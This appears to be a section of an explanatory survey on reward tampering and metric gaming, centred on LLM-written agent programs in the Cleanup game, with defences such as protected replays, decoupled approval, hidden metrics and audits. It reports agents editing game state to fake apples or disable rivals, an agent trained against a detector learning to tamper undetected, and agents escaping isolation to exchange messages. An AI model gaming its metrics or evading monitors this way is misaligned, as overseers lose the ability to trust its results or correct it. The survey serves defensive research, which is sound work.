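Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents found a way to exchange messages in July 2026. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely as agents become more capable. Gallego advises designers to assume an attacker at least as capable as the model that writes the programs.

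In his follow-up study, where the scoring was out of the coding agent's reach, he found no gaming in the final set-ups, but he made no unprotected runs for comparison. He calls the checks on new code a "non-leaky boundary", meaning that the coding agent never loses a whole round to an invalid program, but checks of the same kind let all five exploits through.

### Computing the metric from a protected record

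A designer can allow edits but compute the metric from data they do not affect. In a simulated game, for example, the software can log every agent's actions, replay them under the original rules in a separate copy of the game that the agents cannot access, and compute the metric from that replay.

Suppose at step 200 of Cleanup the river is too dirty for apples to grow and no apple is ripe. Agent 3 is standing next to a bare patch. Agent 0's program marks the patch as ripe and returns the action "stand". Agent 3's program finds an apple one cell ahead and returns "forward". The live game moves agent 3 onto the patch and gives it one point.

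The log for this step contains only the ten actions. In the replay, agent 3 also moves forward, but the patch is bare because nobody has cleaned the river, so the move earns nothing. The live game adds 0.001 to efficiency (one point divided by 1,000 steps), while the replay adds zero because it counts only apples that the rules could have produced.

If nobody edits the state and the replay uses the same random numbers, the two scores match exactly, so a mismatch reveals tampering or a software fault. But the replayed score is not a fair estimate of what the agents could have earned, because once agent 0 has created an apple, the other agents may walk towards apples that do not exist in the replay. Discarding the episode is safer than using the replayed score.

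Replaying only the actions also misses one of the edits. The table shows what would happen if agent 0 made each basic edit among simple harvesters.

| Edit by agent 0 | Effect on the replayed score |
|---|---|
| Moves itself onto apples | The gain disappears, because agent 0 never reaches those apples |
| Removes all waste | The gain disappears, because the river stays dirty |
| Creates apples | The gain disappears, because the patches stay bare |
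| Disables rivals | The gain remains, because the log shows the rivals standing still |

The example program in the prompt returns "stand" whenever its agent is out of play. If the simple harvesters do the same, the log will show nine agents that stood still for the whole episode and one that walked around and collected about 100 apples. The rules allow this, so the replay gives agent 0 nearly the same return, and peace is at its maximum of 10. To catch this edit, the software has to compare the two games' states as well as their scores, because the time-out timers would differ from the first step onward.

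A replay needs complete rules and a complete log, so it would not work for a real orchard, where the nearest equivalent is a record kept by people with no stake in the score. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives an example from English hospitals, which in the 2000s had targets for waiting times in emergency departments. According to official figures, staff saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been seen that quickly.

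The survey could not show how much of the gap came from false reporting. Some hospitals made patients wait in queues of ambulances, and the official figures would miss that time if they counted the wait only from when patients entered the hospital. Patients may also misremember how long they waited. But the survey did reveal that something was wrong, which the hospitals' own figures could not.

### Removing the reason to tamper

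Everitt and colleagues look for ways to design an agent's rewards so that the agent gains nothing by tampering. One is to base rewards on the full history of the agent's actions and observations. They show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering. They prove this with a function that rewards the agent only as long as it has followed that policy. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, such a function would reward an agent for taking one step up, then one step right, and then stopping.

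As they point out, such a function is of little use, because anyone who could write it could program the policy directly. A useful function would detect success however the agent achieved it. The replay in Cleanup comes close because it scores a sequence of actions without prescribing one, but this works only because the designer knows the rules exactly.

Another proposal, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, bases rewards on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that covers its camera with pictures of diamonds sees diamonds everywhere, but if it predicts the world well, it still knows where the real ones are, so a reward computed from its beliefs would not go up.

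For this to work, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. The agent must also have no reason to tamper with its own predictions. Everitt and colleagues show that it has none if the reward function stays fixed, the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions, and the agent plans as if it would always use its current model.

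Belief-based rewards would not have prevented the exploits in Cleanup. Gallego's programs take in a state and return an action, so they have no beliefs to base a reward on. An agent with accurate beliefs would still believe that the created apples were ripe. To prevent the exploits, the reward would have to depend on the agent's beliefs about how the apples got there.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) replaces rewards for results with a supervisor's ratings of individual actions. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and uses the rating to learn only about the rated action.

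Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to any rating that arrives in that step. An agent that receives ratings of its own actions sees 1 when it works and 10 when it presses, so it learns to press. A decoupled agent that presses the button half the time sees an extra 5 points on average, whichever action it asks about. Its average rating is 6 for working and 5 for pressing, so it learns to work.

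In general, if $A(s,k)$ is the supervisor's true rating of action $k$ in state $s$, and tampering adds $c$, the average rating that the agent sees is

$$A(s,k) + \mathbb{E}[c].$$

The second term is the same for every $k$, so it cannot change which action looks best. This holds only if tampering adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about, and Uesato and colleagues concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise only their own ratings. For example, an agent might persuade its supervisor that persuasion is good.

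They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, so an agent could change the feedback by pushing or throwing a block. The table gives the results for one task. An episode counts as tampering if the feedback the agent saw was ever far from the true feedback.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
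| Learns from rewards that it can alter | 78% | 1.0 |
| Learns from ratings of its own actions | 18% | 13.4 |
| Learns from decoupled ratings | 6% | 13.7 |
| Learns from rewards that it cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% was probably accidental. Decoupling reduced tampering to the same level, though a version of the method that used a different learning algorithm still tampered in 12% of episodes. Switching to ratings produced most of the improvement, even without decoupling. An agent that tries only to get a good rating for its next action has no reason to look for a block, though it will throw one it happens to pass.

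The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so its ratings were much better than most designers could expect to get. In Cleanup, a human supervisor would have to judge whether agent 3 should clean the river now, which depends on how many apples will grow later and who will pick them. Decoupling makes this harder because the supervisor must also rate actions that nobody carries out. Decoupling would also give up the main convenience of a social metric, being able to compute it from the results without knowing what good play looks like.

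### Several metrics, hidden metrics and unfamiliar partners

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics together, partly because they are harder to game at once. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring.

This is a good argument if each metric takes separate effort to raise. But the apple-maker raised efficiency and sustainability together without clearly lowering equality or peace, so an observer who required good scores on all four metrics would probably have accepted the group.

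The same paper describes a case of this outside games. At least 22 US states use software to grade essays, mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar. Computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scores well because it raises all of these measures at once.

Extra metrics help only if no single edit can raise them all. In Cleanup, an observer could add the amount of waste in the river as a metric, which would expose an agent that creates apples and leaves the river dirty, but not one that deletes the waste. Counting shots of the cleaning beam would reveal both, unless agents fired at bare ground to gain one point a shot. The observer could then count only the waste that the beam removes, but an agent with write access could put waste in front of the beam. Any metric computed from a state that agents can rewrite has this weakness, so a set of metrics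 is a defence against gaming but cannot replace control over the state.

Keeping a metric out of the optimization target can work well against gaming. In the follow-up study, the worst-off agent's return showed the harm done by programs tuned for efficiency. That return was not the target in those runs, so nothing had pushed it up.

A designer can deliberately protect some metrics by keeping them out of both the feedback and the selection. However, a hidden metric cannot help a model correct its programs, as dense feedback seemed to in Cleanup. It also becomes an ordinary target if the designer keeps rejecting programs until one scores well on it. Holding back random seeds is easier, but testing on them detects only programs that fit particular seeds. It would not detect a program that creates apples, because that works on every seed.

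Keeping scoring rules secret can have worse effects. Publishing them would have removed the agents' main motive for attacking Hugging Face, though it would also have shown that submitting the proof was enough.

Evaluators can also protect a metric by changing the other players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces more than 80 test scenarios in which agents meet partners they never met in training. The results show whether agents can cooperate in general or have only learned to fit in with familiar partners.

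Testing agents with unfamiliar partners would not expose the apple-maker, which did equally well among simple harvesters and cooperators. An observer might take this consistency as a sign that it was an unusually good partner. The test is more useful for detecting an agent that depends on others' work. For example, the agent that moved itself onto apples did far worse among partners that never cleaned.

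### Making honest work the cheapest way to score

When agents can game a metric but cannot change the environment it is computed from, a designer can try to choose a metric that rewards honest work more than gaming. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple version of this problem. A judge announces a rule for accepting or rejecting candidates. The candidates then change their features if acceptance is worth the effort or expense, but the changes do not make them better candidates.

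Suppose the judge wants to accept only groups that can really harvest at least 100 apples. A group loses 1 point of payoff for every ten false apples it adds to its count, and gains 3 points if it is accepted. Any group will then add up to 30 false apples if this gets it accepted. The judge can allow for this by setting the threshold at 130, which only those groups will reach.

The higher threshold restores the judge's accuracy but harms honest groups. A group with a real harvest of 110 now has to invent 20 apples to pass. The method also requires the judge to know how much effort faking takes. If it takes none, as with a program that can write to the game, no threshold separates good groups from bad ones.

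*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) treats some effort as real improvement. An agent divides its effort among activities that each raise one or more measured features, and a judge combines the features into a score. The paper shows that if some score that rises with the features can make the agent choose a given mix of activities, a weighted sum of the features can too.

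Suppose a judge measures a group's harvest and how many times the group fires the cleaning beam. The numbers in this example are invented. The first two columns of numbers show how much one unit of effort adds to each feature, and the other two show the resulting score under two choices of weights.

| Activity | Harvest | Shots | Score if harvest counts double | Score if shots count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
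| Cleaning dirty water | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Firing at clean water | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Creating apples and faking shots | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Without the last row, the judge can get the group to clean by giving harvest more weight than shots. With ten units of effort, the group then scores 50 if it cleans and 30 if it fires at clean water. If shots count double, it scores 40 if it cleans and 60 if it fires at clean water. Splitting effort equally between the two would then score 50, still less than only firing at clean water.

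No weights can make cleaning the best choice once the group can create apples and fake shots, because these edits raise both features more than cleaning does for the same effort. Any more complicated score that rises with both features has the same problem. The designer must either make the edits impossible or measure something they do not raise.

Sometimes the metrics leave out important work. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) show in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that strong rewards for the measured part of a job can then do harm, because workers neglect the rest. Teachers paid by test scores may stop teaching what the test doesn't cover. Depending on how the tasks compete for the worker's attention, the best contract may reward the measured task only weakly or pay a fixed wage.

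A fixed wage works in their model because people will do some work without extra pay. Gallego's programs have no such tendency, although the language model that writes them may have acquired one in training. In policy synthesis, a weak incentive could mean showing the language model a metric without telling it to maximise it, or stopping once the score is good enough. Either choice gives up some of the gains that stronger optimisation might bring.

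### Metrics that change what they measure

A metric can change behaviour even when nobody means to game it, and a designer may then keep updating it in response. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study predictions that influence the outcomes they predict in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They ask what happens if someone repeatedly fits a model to the latest data, publishes its predictions and collects new data from the people who respond.

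Suppose an observer publishes a prediction $\theta$ of how many apples groups will harvest. The groups treat it as a target, and their harvest becomes $1000 + 0.5\,\theta$. After a prediction of 1,000, they harvest 1,500. The observer predicts 1,500 next, and they harvest 1,750. The predictions settle at 2,000, which is *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best prediction for the behaviour it causes.

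If groups responded more strongly, with a harvest of $1000 + 1.2\,\theta$, the same procedure would give 2,200, then 3,640, and never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated fitting converges if behaviour is not too sensitive to the predictions, given certain conditions on how prediction errors are measured. In this example, raising the prediction by one apple must change the harvest by less than one apple.

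Stability is a weak guarantee for a social metric. A prediction of 2,000 apples would be equally stable whether the groups cleaned the river or created the apples, so the observer can keep the metric accurate about the harvest without learning anything about cooperation.

### Audits and penalties

An audit can deter tampering if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If $p$ is the chance of catching an agent, $F$ the penalty and $G$ the gain, the condition is

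$$pF > G .$$

Creating apples among simple harvesters earned agent 0 an extra 982 points. If audits catch one case in ten and a caught agent keeps that gain, the penalty has to exceed 9,820 points to make this unprofitable on average. If the audit also removes the gain, the penalty has to exceed 8,838 points. Both figures are far more than an agent can earn in an episode, so taking back only the episode's points would not be enough.

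The condition also assumes that whoever chooses the behaviour cares about the penalty. In a loop that generates many programs, the only consequence of a rejection may be another attempt. If an audit independently catches each tampering program with 90% probability, and the loop produces ten of them, the probability that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

Uesato and colleagues tried to train an agent not to tamper by penalising it, but failed. They trained a neural network on labelled examples to detect tampering, then used it to penalise the agent during training. The software also ended an episode whenever the network estimated the probability of tampering at more than 50%. The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an agent that had not trained against it.

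An agent trained against the detector learned to evade it. It alternated between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, whereas the usual cheat was to move one block straight to the desired place. The agent tampered in 84% of episodes, slightly more than without a detector, and in 46% of all episodes it tampered undetected. Its average return was 1.2, so it had hardly learned the real task.

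Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release an agent, which avoids training the agent to evade it. They also warn that an agent trained against a detector may seem to have stopped tampering when it has only become harder to catch. The same could happen in a loop that rewrites programs if every rejection came with an explanation of what the detector had found.

People can audit programs more directly by reading them. In Gallego's follow-up, the coding agent worked in a repository that stored its changes to the code, so an inspector could check both discarded and final versions. Reading the code takes time and skill, and it becomes harder when many agents work on the same code.

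*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a system in which language models edit a shared meeting schedule. The software accepts a change only if it lowers a numerical measure of the schedule's faults. Rodriguez recommends logging who proposed each change and the measure's value at the time, using several unrelated measures, adding detectors for gaming, and making regular comparisons with human judgement. He did not test these safeguards against agents that game the measure. He also points out that checking changes one at a time can miss a problem that appears only after several steps, each of which seemed to be an improvement.

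Undetected tampering can also harm agents that follow the rules. Thomas and Uminsky describe US schools where staff altered pupils' test scores. When those pupils moved on to an honest teacher, their scores could fall back to a normal level, and the teacher could lose their job for the apparent decline. A synthesis loop that keeps only improvements can penalize honest programs in the same way. If it accepted the apple-maker's efficiency of 5.99 as the score to beat in Cleanup, it would reject every honest program that Gallego reported for the game.
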